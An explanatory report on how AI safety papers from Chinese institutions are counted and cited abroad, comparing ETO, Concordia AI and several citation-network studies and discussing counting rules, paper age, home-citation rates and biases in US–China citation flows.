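# How Chinese AI Safety Research Is Cited and Used Abroad

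## What counts as a Chinese safety paper, a citation and a use

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend without causing harm. For example, some researchers test whether a chatbot will help a user make a weapon, and others look for training methods that make it refuse. Chinese institutions are the second-largest source of English-language AI safety papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts 6,772 papers with a Chinese address for 2019 to 2024, compared with 11,829 with an American one. Universities do most of the Chinese work. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, identified 28 key research groups in July 2026, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding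 Remains Unclear* (2026).

The number of papers a country publishes is a poor measure of whether anyone abroad uses them. The usual evidence of use is a citation, an entry in one paper's reference list that points to another paper. Citation totals by country exist for AI safety, but figures on which countries cite which others are available only for AI or science as a whole. The people who compile these figures use different databases and different rules for deciding which country a paper comes from, so two careful counts of the same papers can differ widely.

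### How a citation count is made

ETO's figures come from the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles. ETO's staff build it from five sources, including the open index OpenAlex and arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The same paper often appears several times, for instance as a preprint and a conference paper. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus explains that a program treats two records as one article if they share, for example, a title and a year. When the program misses a match, each record shows only part of the paper's citations.

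A classifier, a program trained on human-labelled examples, then picks out the safety papers. ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers at the centre independently marked 256 of these articles and agreed with the staff on 75% of them, so even specialists differ on what counts as safety research. When ETO checked the classifier against human labels, about 73% of the articles it picked were safety articles, and it found about 80% of all the safety articles. If those rates hold across the corpus, about 27% of the papers on the list do not belong there. ETO reports these rates only for all countries combined, so it is unclear whether the classifier makes more mistakes on Chinese papers.

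The other common way to identify safety papers is by keyword. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, all chosen by hand, and then used a language model to check every match. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms.

A paper's country comes from the organisations in its author addresses, regardless of the authors' nationality, so a researcher from Chengdu who works at Stanford adds to the American total. ETO has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its corpus, and it uses an international list of country codes that may separate Hong Kong from mainland China.

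The last step is to match references. Most of the corpus's sources list the works that each article cites, and a program links each entry to the corresponding article. An article's citation count is the number of later articles whose lists include it. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the public website that presents the figures, defines top-cited articles as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year, so a 2024 article is compared only with others from 2024.

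The count excludes papers outside the database, which leaves out a lot of Chinese work. ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to many Chinese journals, and the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract. When a Chinese-language paper is missing, so are its references, which probably point to Chinese work more often than most papers' references do. The count therefore probably understates how much Chinese researchers cite one another. It is more reliable for the English-language literature, although even there the most recent two years may be substantially incomplete.

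### Broad and narrow definitions of safety

ETO defines safety research as work that focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal side effects. This includes research on robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy or malicious), explainability, unwanted bias, monitoring and the alignment of models with human values. A paper on stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign would qualify. Other broad definitions also include security and privacy, but ETO's leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO itself calls the definition "very broad" in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

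Concordia AI uses a much narrower definition. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers frontier safety, meaning research on the most capable general-purpose models and their severe risks, and on AI models for dangerous areas of science. It excludes work on protecting model weights and data from theft, as well as papers that study smaller models, even when those papers are plainly about safety. By this definition, Concordia found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month in the six months before May 2024. EconoTimes reports that the monthly figure had reached 57 by April 2026. ETO's Chinese total averages more than 90 papers a month across 2019 to 2024, and for most of that period frontier safety was not yet much of a field in China.

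The definition also affects what Chinese research appears to be about. Concordia found little Chinese work on interpretability, the attempt to explain what goes on inside a model, partly, it said, because much of that work uses models too small to meet its criteria. A broad list would narrow this gap, but its citation average is weak evidence about frontier safety because frontier papers are a minority of the list.

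Translation makes the boundary even harder to draw. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. Sheehan (2024) warns in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that this ambiguity blurs extreme risks from AI with cybersecurity and the control of politically sensitive content. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that in policy texts from 2023 to 2025, the words most closely associated with "safety" are "robustness" and "reliability" in American texts and "stability" and "evaluation/testing" in Chinese ones. Researchers may not write as officials do, but English search terms could still miss alignment work described as security or include content filtering described as safety.

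### Which country a paper belongs to

A Chinese safety paper is an AI safety paper with at least one author at an institution in China. Many studies use a stricter definition. Suppose two researchers at different universities in Beijing and one in Boston write a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules. One of the Beijing researchers is the first author, and 30 later papers cite the paper.

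| Counting rule | China's share of the paper | US share of the paper | Citations to China | Citations to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 | 10 |
| Fractional counting, by country | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15 | 15 |
| First-author counting | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

ETO uses full counting, which is simple and suits the question of how many papers Chinese institutions contributed to, but here it counts 30 citations as 60. It also inflates average citations per paper. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that papers with authors in several countries tend to attract more citations. Full counting credits each of those countries with the whole paper, so China's average includes, at full weight, the papers that Chinese researchers wrote with Americans.

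Fractional counting divides credit for a paper into shares that add up to one. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) recommends dividing it by authors or by addresses, because an equal split between organisations ignores how many authors each one has. If a paper had nine authors at one organisation and one at another, each organisation would get half the credit under an equal split.

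First-author counting credits a paper entirely to the first author's country. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) use this method in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* for a network of more than 44 million papers, and they acknowledge that it does not reflect how collaborative science has become. If the jailbreak paper's Boston author were listed first, the paper would not count as Chinese, even though two of its three authors work in Beijing.

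Concordia AI counts papers that it judges to have a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". This standard is hard to apply to companies with offices in several countries. Concordia lists Microsoft Research Asia among the key Chinese groups although its parent company is American, and it leaves ByteDance Research off its map of Chinese groups because the people who did the safety work were in the United States.

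"Western", too, describes where an institution is based. It covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Research by a Chinese citizen at a Californian university is therefore Western. Singapore, Japan and South Korea count as abroad but not as Western. Many studies compare China with the United States alone, and their results may not hold for Europe.

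### Home citation rate and home reference rate

Once every paper is assigned a country, there are two ways to measure how much countries cite their own papers. The table shows a made-up example with two countries, where each country's papers contain 100 references.

| | References to A's papers | References to B's papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In papers from country A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| In papers from country B | 10 | 90 | 100 |
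| Citations received | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The home reference rate is the share of references in a country's papers that point to work from the same country. For A, this is 40 of the 100 references in the top row, or 40%. The home citation rate is the share of citations to a country's papers that come from the same country. For A, this is 40 of the 50 citations in the first column, or 80%. A's researchers therefore draw mostly on foreign work, even though most citations to A's papers come from home. For B, the home reference rate is the higher of the two, at 90% compared with 60%.

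Now suppose B's researchers give A's papers 40 of their 100 references instead of 10. A's home citation rate drops from 80% to 50%, but its home reference rate stays at 40% because A's researchers still cite as they did before. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, call these the self-citation rate and the self-reference rate. A country's home reference rate depends only on what its own researchers cite, whereas its home citation rate also depends on what researchers elsewhere cite. For Chinese safety papers, the home citation rate indicates how much of their citation count comes from abroad, and the home reference rate indicates how far Chinese researchers use foreign work.

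Both rates rise when a country publishes more, because everyone, including its own researchers, has more of its papers to cite, so neither rate alone shows favouritism. Home bias means citing one's own country's work more than the volume of that work would predict. To find it, researchers compare the rates with a null model, which is a calculation of how citations would be distributed if nationality played no part.

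Joint papers also make it hard to separate home citations from foreign ones. Suppose a team with only American addresses cites the Beijing–Boston jailbreak paper. Deng and colleagues would record a foreign citation for China, because the first author is in Beijing. Baccini and Petrovich describe a broad rule, used by the commercial database SciVal, under which a citation from any of the collaborating countries counts as a home citation. Under that rule, the American citation counts as a home citation for China, so the foreign count misses a Western use of partly Chinese work.

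### Degrees of uptake

Uptake is any later use of a work, from a passing mention to reliance on it. Suppose a Beijing team publishes a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, containing 1,000 harmful requests. An American group might mention it briefly in a survey of earlier work, or use it as a baseline to show that the group's own new benchmark is harder. The group might also run an experiment on the 1,000 requests, or extend the Beijing team's method for writing them, perhaps to spoken requests. In the strongest cases, a company might use the requests to train or test a model that it then releases, or an official report might rely on the results.

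The mention, the baseline, the experiment and the extension each add one to a citation count, provided that the American paper lists the Beijing paper in its references and the database includes the American paper. A paper whose whole argument depends on the benchmark adds no more than a paper that mentions it once, or one that cites it only to say that its questions are bad.

The citation count includes use in released models and official reports only by chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under a mandate from governments, is on arXiv, so a database that includes arXiv papers can pick up its references. A company that trains a model on the Beijing requests but publishes no paper adds nothing to the count. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, separately counts the models that cite each paper, and ETO separately counts citations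 from patents. Someone has to read the text around a reference to tell whether the work was used or only cited as a courtesy, and ETO gets full text from only two of its five sources.

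## How often Chinese safety papers are cited

The average Chinese safety paper has about three-quarters as many citations as the average American one. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *Research Almanac* lists 35.5 citations per article for China and 48.1 for the United States. The almanac was last updated on 11 August 2026, so articles from the end of 2024 had at most about 20 months to be cited. The figures include citations from a country's own researchers.

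The gap looks different among the most cited papers. When ETO's country table is limited to the top-cited 10% of articles, it has 1,643 American articles and 916 Chinese ones. The American articles are 30% of this group, so the whole group numbers about 5,500, or a tenth of the roughly 56,000 safety articles in the Almanac. This shows that ETO ranks safety articles against each other, not against all of science.

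Eight countries appear in both versions of the table. The sixth column shows each country's top-cited safety articles as a percentage of all its safety articles.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Share of articles that are top-cited | Citations per top-cited article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% | 235.3 |
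| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% | 171.8 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% | 187.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% | 188.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% | 161.9 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% | 187.9 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% | 189.5 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% | 132.6 |

A Chinese safety article is very nearly as likely as an American one to become top-cited. If 25 more Chinese articles had been top-cited, the two rates would be equal. Both rates are above 10%, presumably because articles with no recorded country, which still count in the total, are top-cited less often. China's rate is higher than Britain's or Germany's, but Australia's is much higher than China's or the United States'.

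### Where the gap in the averages comes from

Most of the gap comes from the top-cited articles, which average 235 citations for the United States and 172 for China. Without these articles, American papers average about 18 citations and Chinese papers about 14, a small difference in absolute terms. If China's 916 top-cited articles had averaged as many citations as the American ones, China's overall average would have been 44, and the gap between the countries would have been about two-thirds smaller.

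A few famous papers can greatly raise an average. A paper that introduces a widely adopted method can collect thousands of citations, while a respectable paper from the same year collects 30. Both might be top-cited, in which case the success rate counts them equally, but the first raises the average far more. ETO's tables don't include medians, which would show how many citations a typical paper gets.

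ETO counts each joint paper in full for both countries, which also brings their figures closer together. Joint papers make up a larger share of China's 6,772 articles than of America's 11,829, so they affect the Chinese average more. International papers tend to attract more citations, so papers with only Chinese addresses probably average fewer than 35.5.

### Newer papers have had less time

Chinese safety papers are newer on average than American ones, so they have had less time to collect citations. China's annual output of safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. If growth was steady in each country, it was about 36% a year in China and 11% in the United States. About 55% of the Chinese articles from this period would then date from 2023 or 2024, compared with 40% of the American ones.

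To see how much the newness of Chinese papers could matter, suppose every safety article gains ten citations a year, whatever its country. By 2026, an article from 2019 has 70 citations and an article from 2024 has 20. With the growth rates above, the American average is about 42 and the Chinese average is 36.5. China's average is 13% lower even though its papers are cited as often as American papers of the same age. The real gap is 26%, so on these assumptions newness accounts for about half of it.

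That estimate is rough. Papers often collect few citations in their first months, which would make the effect of age larger than estimated. But the boom in language model research may have brought recent papers citations unusually fast, which would make the effect smaller. ETO averages all six years together, so the size of the effect cannot be calculated from the Almanac's averages.

Earlier ETO figures are consistent with the idea that a surge of new papers lowers the average. Safety articles from 2017 to 2022 averaged 33 citations. The average was 28 for 2018 to 2023, which included an especially large jump in output in 2023. AI articles in general averaged 16 in both periods.

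Statisticians usually handle this problem by comparing papers only with others of the same age. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, adjusts citation counts for subfield and publication year, and waits at least two years before scoring an article as highly cited. ETO doesn't adjust its averages this way, but it does choose its top-cited group by comparing articles from the same year. The success rates of 13.9% and 13.5% are therefore better evidence than the averages of how Chinese papers compare with American ones.

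India shows why both measures are useful. Its average of only 13 citations could be low because many of its papers are new, as its output grew even faster than China's. However, the papers' age cannot explain why just 4.3% of Indian articles are top-cited among articles of the same year.

Paper age still affects the top-cited averages of 235 and 172. ETO selects top-cited papers by comparing them with others from the same year, but it then averages citations across all six years. A larger share of the Chinese papers in the group is probably recent, and recent papers have had less time to be cited.

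### Universities and companies

Tsinghua University has 145 top-cited safety articles, more than any other organisation. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has 126, though it has published more safety articles overall than Tsinghua. The table compares the six universities and research institutes that are on both of ETO's top-ten lists, one for all safety articles and one for top-cited articles. The figures in the fourth and last columns are calculated from ETO's.

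| Organisation | Articles | Citations per article | Share of articles that are top-cited | Citations per top-cited article | Citations per other article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 19.5% | 365.7 | 24 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 24.7% | 162.9 | 22 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 16.8% | 211.3 | 19 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 | 19.0% | 286.7 | 23 |
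| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 20.9% | 246.1 | 25 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 21.1% | 295.0 | 28 |

Nearly a quarter of Tsinghua's safety articles are top-cited, a higher share than at any of the four American universities. Its other articles average 22 citations, close to Carnegie Mellon's 24. Yet Carnegie Mellon's overall average is 60% higher, because its top-cited articles average more than twice as many citations as Tsinghua's. Very few papers may account for this difference. A single paper with 10,000 citations would contribute 79 of the 366 citations that Carnegie Mellon's top-cited articles average.

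Tsinghua is therefore very good at producing well-cited papers, but less so at producing the few most-cited ones. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body with many institutes, has a smaller share of top-cited articles, but they average more citations than Tsinghua's top-cited articles.

One American company, almost certainly Google, is far ahead of other companies. Google led ETO's previous list of organisations and has no other row in the current one. The company's 363 articles average 199.5 citations, and its 119 top-cited articles average 540. Its articles are only 3% of the American total, but removing them would lower the American average from 48.1 to 43.3 and close more than a third of the gap with China. Removing Tsinghua's articles, which make up 9% of China's total, would lower China's average only from 35.5 to 33.5.

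Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, have 363 safety articles between them, the same number as Google. Tencent's 162 articles average 73.6 citations, Alibaba's 125 average 77.9 and Baidu's 76 average 63.1. All three averages are well below Google's and Microsoft's (99.7), but above Nvidia's (61.2), Amazon's (59) and IBM's (45). Tencent's and Alibaba's are also slightly above Meta's (70.5).

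### The falling American share

ETO's two earlier analyses of AI safety research cover 2017 to 2022 (*The state of global AI safety research*) and 2018 to 2023. Comparing them with the current figures seems to show a steep American decline.

| Period | All safety articles | US share | China's share | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited | Chinese articles per 100 American ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
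| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% | 30 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% | 40 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% | 57 |

The American share halved within two updates, which is suspicious because each period overlaps heavily with the one before it. Moving from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 drops one year and adds another. American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, so this change should have raised the American total. Instead, the total fell from about 13,500 articles (30% of 45,000) to 11,829, which means some American articles are no longer counted.

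Changes to the database are the likely reason. In October 2025 ETO updated its data sources and the program that matches author addresses to organisations. If the program finds no country for an article, the article counts towards the worldwide total but not towards any country's, so more such articles lower the American share. The ten largest producers now account for at most 57% of all safety articles, even with joint papers counted more than once. Smaller countries wrote some of the rest, but many of the articles probably have no recorded country.

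Google's ranking suggests the same thing. It produced the most safety articles in 2018–2023 and, if the unnamed company is Google, it is now seventh. ETO does not group the parts of a company under their parent, so a change in the matching program could split Google's papers among several names.

The number of Chinese articles per 100 American ones doesn't depend on the worldwide total, so it avoids the denominator problem. It has nearly doubled, from 30 to 57. The two countries' growth rates would produce a smaller rise in two years, so changes in how ETO assigns articles to countries may also have affected this number. China is certainly catching up in volume, but these three analyses don't reliably show how fast.

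For 2017 to 2022, China's share of top-cited articles was about 1.7 times its share of all safety articles. The American ratio was about 1.5, so a Chinese safety paper was somewhat more likely than an American one to be top-cited. For 2018 to 2023 the two ratios were about equal, and they have stayed close since. China's small advantage disappeared as its output multiplied, perhaps because the early papers came from a few strong groups and many others then joined in. But the percentages are rounded and the database has changed, so there could be other explanations.

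### Citations in AI as a whole

In AI research generally, China appears to have overtaken the United States in average citations per paper. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, uses figures that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles from OpenAlex. China's average has been higher since about 2019, and for 2025 Hung reports about 38 citations per paper for China and 15 for the United States. In safety research, the United States has the higher average.

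The 2025 figure for China is hard to believe. Papers from 2025 had been out for about a year at most when Hung obtained the data, yet the Chinese average of 38 is more than twice the average ETO found for AI articles from 2018 to 2023. The American average falls for more recent papers, as expected since they have had less time to be cited, but the Chinese average rises. Perhaps the OECD's figure measures something other than citations to that year's papers, or OpenAlex has faulty records for recent Chinese papers. The Chinese lead may be real, but these figures are weak evidence of its size.

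Hung also looks at high-impact papers, the top quarter of AI papers by citations per year since publication. Among the 11 countries and the European Union compared, China had about 48% of the high-impact papers and 38% of all AI papers in 2025. The United States had 13% to 14% of the high-impact papers and 15% to 16% of all papers. On these figures, a Chinese AI paper was about 1.4 times as likely as an American one to be high-impact. This measure uses the same citation records as the average, so any error in the 2025 records could inflate it too.

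Data on the most-cited papers point in the same direction as Hung's findings. According to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), Stanford University's latest AI Index found that China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. In safety, by contrast, China is weakest among the most-cited papers.

ETO's and Hung's figures are not comparable enough for the difference between them to measure a safety penalty. OpenAlex has author affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications, and Hung counts only mainland China as China. Hung also uses fractional counting for publication shares, whereas ETO uses full counting. Still, Chinese papers seem to do less well against American ones in safety than in AI generally, though the citation records alone cannot explain why.

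### Frontier safety papers

ETO's averages are weak evidence about frontier safety, and there seems to be no similar citation average for Chinese frontier papers alone. Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition of its report, along with a companion website, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* on 14 July. EconoTimes' account of that edition covers the number of papers and research groups but includes no citation figures.

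The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* gives no citation counts for papers in its section on technical research. The report sorts papers from April 2023 to May 2024 by topic and notes each paper's last two or three authors, who probably guided the work. It lists eleven key research groups, each with a member who held that position on at least three papers.

The report does use citations to judge the people who lead these groups. Seven of the 11 had at least one leading author on Stanford researchers' citation-based list of the top 2% of scientists in each field. Concordia took this as a sign that the groups' future safety work would be good, but called its measures "incomplete and lagging". The list ran only to the end of 2022, before any of the safety papers in the collection came out. It shows that established researchers had moved into frontier safety, but not whether anyone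 cited their work in that field.

Even a full citation count would be hard to interpret at present. Concordia's monthly count of Chinese frontier papers rose from about 6 in mid-2023 to around 36 in June 2025, and it was still growing in 2026. Most of the papers are therefore very new, and their average citation count would reflect their age more than how other researchers regard them. ETO's lists of the ten leading organisations by safety articles and by top-cited safety articles are not much help either, because both omit Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that co-authored roughly one in ten of the frontier papers in Concordia's 2026 report.

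## Who cites whom between China and the West

Chinese researchers cite American work much more than American researchers cite Chinese work. The studies that measure each direction separately show this, but they cover machine learning or all of science, and none covers AI safety on its own. Their citation data also end in 2023 at the latest, before most safety research on large language models was published. It is less clear whether Chinese researchers also cite American work less than expected, because that depends on the baseline used.

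### Papers at one machine learning conference

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, studied papers published from 2012 to 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They took the papers' references from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, and the authors' institutions from AMiner, a Chinese database of researchers. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but only 9% of the citations in American papers, while American papers made up 60% of the sample but 34% of the citations in Chinese papers.

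The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

| | American papers | Chinese papers | American papers per Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references in American papers | 41% | 9% | 4.6 |
| Share of references in Chinese papers | 34% | 21% | 1.6 |
| Share of the sample | 60% | 34% | 1.8 |

In papers published at the same conference in the same decade, American authors cited 4.6 American papers for every Chinese one, while Chinese authors cited 1.6 American papers for every Chinese one.

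It is harder to tell which group is further from even-handed, because the sample contains too many Chinese papers. Chinese authors come close to the sample's ratio of 1.8, which seems to put nearly all the neglect on the American side. But Chinese institutions wrote only 13.6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021, compared with 34% of those in the sample. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AMiner covers Chinese researchers better than others. Authors also cite older papers, from years when China published less.

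*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. At 13 top AI conferences, the United States had 55% of the papers in 2010 and China 13%, or 4.2 American papers for every Chinese one. By 2019 the shares were 51% and 31%, a ratio of 1.6. American authors cited almost even-handedly if judged by the 2010 ratio, but favoured American work if judged by the 2019 ratio. Chinese authors favoured Chinese work by the 2010 ratio and were even-handed by the 2019 ratio. The papers they could all cite came from the whole period and earlier, so both groups probably favoured their own country's work.

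American authors also cited European papers more often than Chinese ones, although the sample had six times as many Chinese papers. The European sample was small, at about 100 papers.

The comparison covers only 1,792 of the 9,460 NeurIPS papers, or 19%. Zhao and colleagues first dropped 4,038 papers because AMiner listed none of their authors. They then removed papers from large corporate labs such as Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Huawei, which rarely list their authors' offices. Finally, they removed papers from outside the three regions and papers with authors in more than one of them. Researchers who collaborate across regions probably also read more of each other's work, so excluding their joint papers may exaggerate the separation. Excluding the corporate labs would matter a great deal in safety research, where Google's papers appear to receive many citations.

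The study is therefore useful mainly as history. One of its examples is Deep Forest, a method from Nanjing University that uses layers of decision trees instead of a neural network. It had more than 600 citations by 2022, most of them Chinese.

### Language processing papers

Research on language processing is closer to today's work on chatbots. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used about 70,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of the field's conferences, to calculate the share of each country's references that went to every other country up to 2021.

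In each of the ten countries that publish most, researchers cited their own country's papers more than any other's. They also cited American, British, German and Canadian papers heavily. Researchers in the five that publish most cited very little work from China, India, Spain or Italy. But references have become less concentrated. On a scale where 0 means a country spreads its references equally, the average for the ten countries fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021.

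Rungta and colleagues do not adjust these shares for how much each country publishes, so a low share for China could partly reflect the small number of early Chinese papers. They also count only citations between papers in the archive, which leaves out machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS. When they checked 1,000 papers by hand, the program had assigned exactly the right countries to 84.5% of them.

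### Fewer citations between the US and China than expected

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) use a much larger sample in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. They took nearly two million AI papers (1990 to 2021) from OpenAlex and added 1.24 million papers from other fields (up to 2023) that cite them. For each year they built a network of countries, with links weighted by the number of citations between each pair. They built a second network for joint papers.

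Raw counts mostly reflect the size of the countries. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 joint papers with French researchers, about 5% of Italy's international joint papers. Tunisian researchers wrote only 52 with French researchers, but these made up almost 15% of Tunisia's total. Gallo and colleagues use a null model to judge whether a link is strong or weak for countries of a given size.

A program generates 500 random versions of each year's network. In these versions, every country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of citations given and received, but the program chooses at random who cites whom. The average of the 500 versions is the expected number of citations for each pair of countries. The z-score then measures how far the real number is from the expected one:

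z = (observed citations − expected citations) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical amount by which the random versions differ from their average. Suppose two countries exchange 600 citations in reality and 1,000 on average in the random versions, with a standard deviation of 800. Their z-score is (600 − 1,000) / 800 = −0.5. A score above zero means that two countries exchange more citations than expected.

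The US–China score was negative for both citations and joint papers, and it fell further between 2000 and 2021. The number of citations between the two countries has risen steadily since the 1990s, and since 2008 it has been higher than for any other pair. The citation score still fell because the expected number rose faster, as both countries gave and received many more citations worldwide.

The falling score means that the US and China exchange fewer citations than their citations to and from the rest of the world would predict. It does not measure home bias, because the networks contain only links between different countries. The growth of the field does not seem to explain the fall either. With some null models, the same percentage shortfall gives a lower z-score when the numbers are larger. In this one, the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the expected number, so growth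 alone should have little effect.

Gallo and colleagues add citations in both directions together, which is the main weakness of their score for studying who cites whom. The score shows that China and the United States are separating, but not which country is responsible. If Chinese researchers cited American work less and American researchers cited Chinese work more, the total might not change.

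### Which countries have moved towards China

Other countries have moved in different directions since 2000. Gallo and colleagues use citations and joint papers to classify the 30 most productive countries by whether their scores with China and the US rose or fell. They repeat this with another null model, which picks two citation links at random and swaps their targets. If a French paper cites an American one and a Japanese paper cites a Chinese one, the swap produces a French citation to China and a Japanese citation to the US. Even after many swaps, each country makes and receives the same number of citations as in the real data.

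| Countries | Main null model | Swapping model |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Towards the US, away from China | Towards the US, away from China |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from the US | Towards China, away from the US |
| France, Israel, Netherlands | Towards both | Towards only one of the two |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Towards both | Towards neither |
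| Australia, Spain | Towards China | Towards neither |

The first two rows are the most reliable. Britain and Germany, the two largest AI producers after China and the US, have moved closer to the US and further from China. The claim that some countries act as bridges between the US and China is weaker, because no country moves towards both in the swapping model. Gallo and colleagues trust their main model more, because nobody knows how many swaps are enough to make a network properly random. Still, the evidence that much of western Europe has drawn closer to Chinese AI research depends on the choice of model.

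These are changes over two decades, not current levels. India moved away from the US but still writes more joint papers with it than the null model predicts. Similarly, a country can move towards China and still cite far more American work than Chinese work.

### Each direction measured separately

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, keep the two directions apart. Their data cover all sciences from 2000 to 2022, with 39 million publications from 95 countries. They start from cities, and model the number of citations that papers in city *i* give to papers in city *j*:

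expected citations = α × f(t) × nᵢ × nⱼ × θⱼ × C ÷ d^β

nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of papers from the two cities, and θⱼ is how readily papers from the cited city attract citations in general. f(t) adjusts for the years between the two papers, d is the distance between the cities, β is how strongly distance matters, and α sets the overall level. C is the citing country's preference for the cited country after adjusting for the other factors.

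Researchers in both China and the US strongly prefer work from their own country. Chinese researchers also have a far stronger preference for American work than American researchers have for Chinese work, for which they show almost no preference. Across all countries, the average preference for American papers has stayed clearly positive, while the preference for Chinese papers has improved but remains negative. Earlier studies that Deng and colleagues review also found that every country over-cites American papers, and that American researchers cite Chinese papers less than papers from other countries.

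The model measures each citing country's preferences relative to one another, so they average out to neutral across all the countries it could cite. A preference near zero therefore doesn't mean that American researchers never cite Chinese papers.

The direction of the imbalance is more certain than its exact size. If papers from a whole country attract few citations everywhere, the model can account for this through the country's cities (θ) or through the country itself (C). The equations alone don't determine how much of the effect belongs to each, so the division depends partly on the starting values that Wu and colleagues assume.

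Wu and colleagues also left out conference papers and preprints, a serious gap for AI because much of the important work appears at conferences or on arXiv. Computer science is only one of eight subjects in their physical sciences group. They found the same imbalance between China and the US in each broad group of sciences, which makes a similar imbalance in AI more likely, but their data don't measure its size.

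### Distance and moving abroad

Geographic distance explains almost none of the citation pattern between China and the West. In the model, the distance coefficient for citations between countries never exceeds about 0.02. At that value, doubling the distance between two cities reduces expected citations by about 1.4%. Distance matters more for joint papers, which are still easier to write with somebody nearby. Their coefficient rose from 0.37 in 2000 to 0.48 in 2022, so doubling the distance now reduces the expected number of joint papers by about 28%.

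Moving to another country also changes researchers' citations much less than it changes their collaboration. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 researchers who moved abroad once and had published for at least five years both before and after the move. They compared each one with researchers who stayed put, matched by country, first year of publication, amount of work and topic. After moving, researchers wrote fewer papers with people in their old country and more with people in the new one. Their citations shifted only slightly towards the new country, and most still came from elsewhere.

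This is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in the US. China was the second most common destination in the sample, but not among the five most common countries of origin. The five-year rule also excludes anyone who moved after about 2017.

### Foreign citations to the most-cited Chinese papers

Chinese AI papers nevertheless have many foreign readers. CSET found that the Chinese papers among the top 5% of AI papers by citations received 35% of their citations from outside China. These foreign citations grew steadily in number over the 2010s. Over the same decade, China went from producing half as many top papers as the US to roughly the same number. But American papers still received more citations from other countries, which CSET attributes to closer ties between the US and other leading producers of AI research.

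Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, found that no more than half of the citations to Chinese AI papers of all kinds came from abroad, a higher share than CSET found. For American papers, the foreign share was above half. Their data cover 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019 in a computer science database, whereas CSET's corpus also included a large Chinese-language source. That source adds citations from Chinese papers, which may be one reason CSET's foreign share is lower.

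Both studies found that the US and China are important to each other, and Min and colleagues report that each supplies a sizeable part of the other's citations. But neither foreign share measures how much of the American literature cites Chinese work. Chinese papers could receive a third of their citations from abroad and still make up a tiny fraction of the references in American papers.

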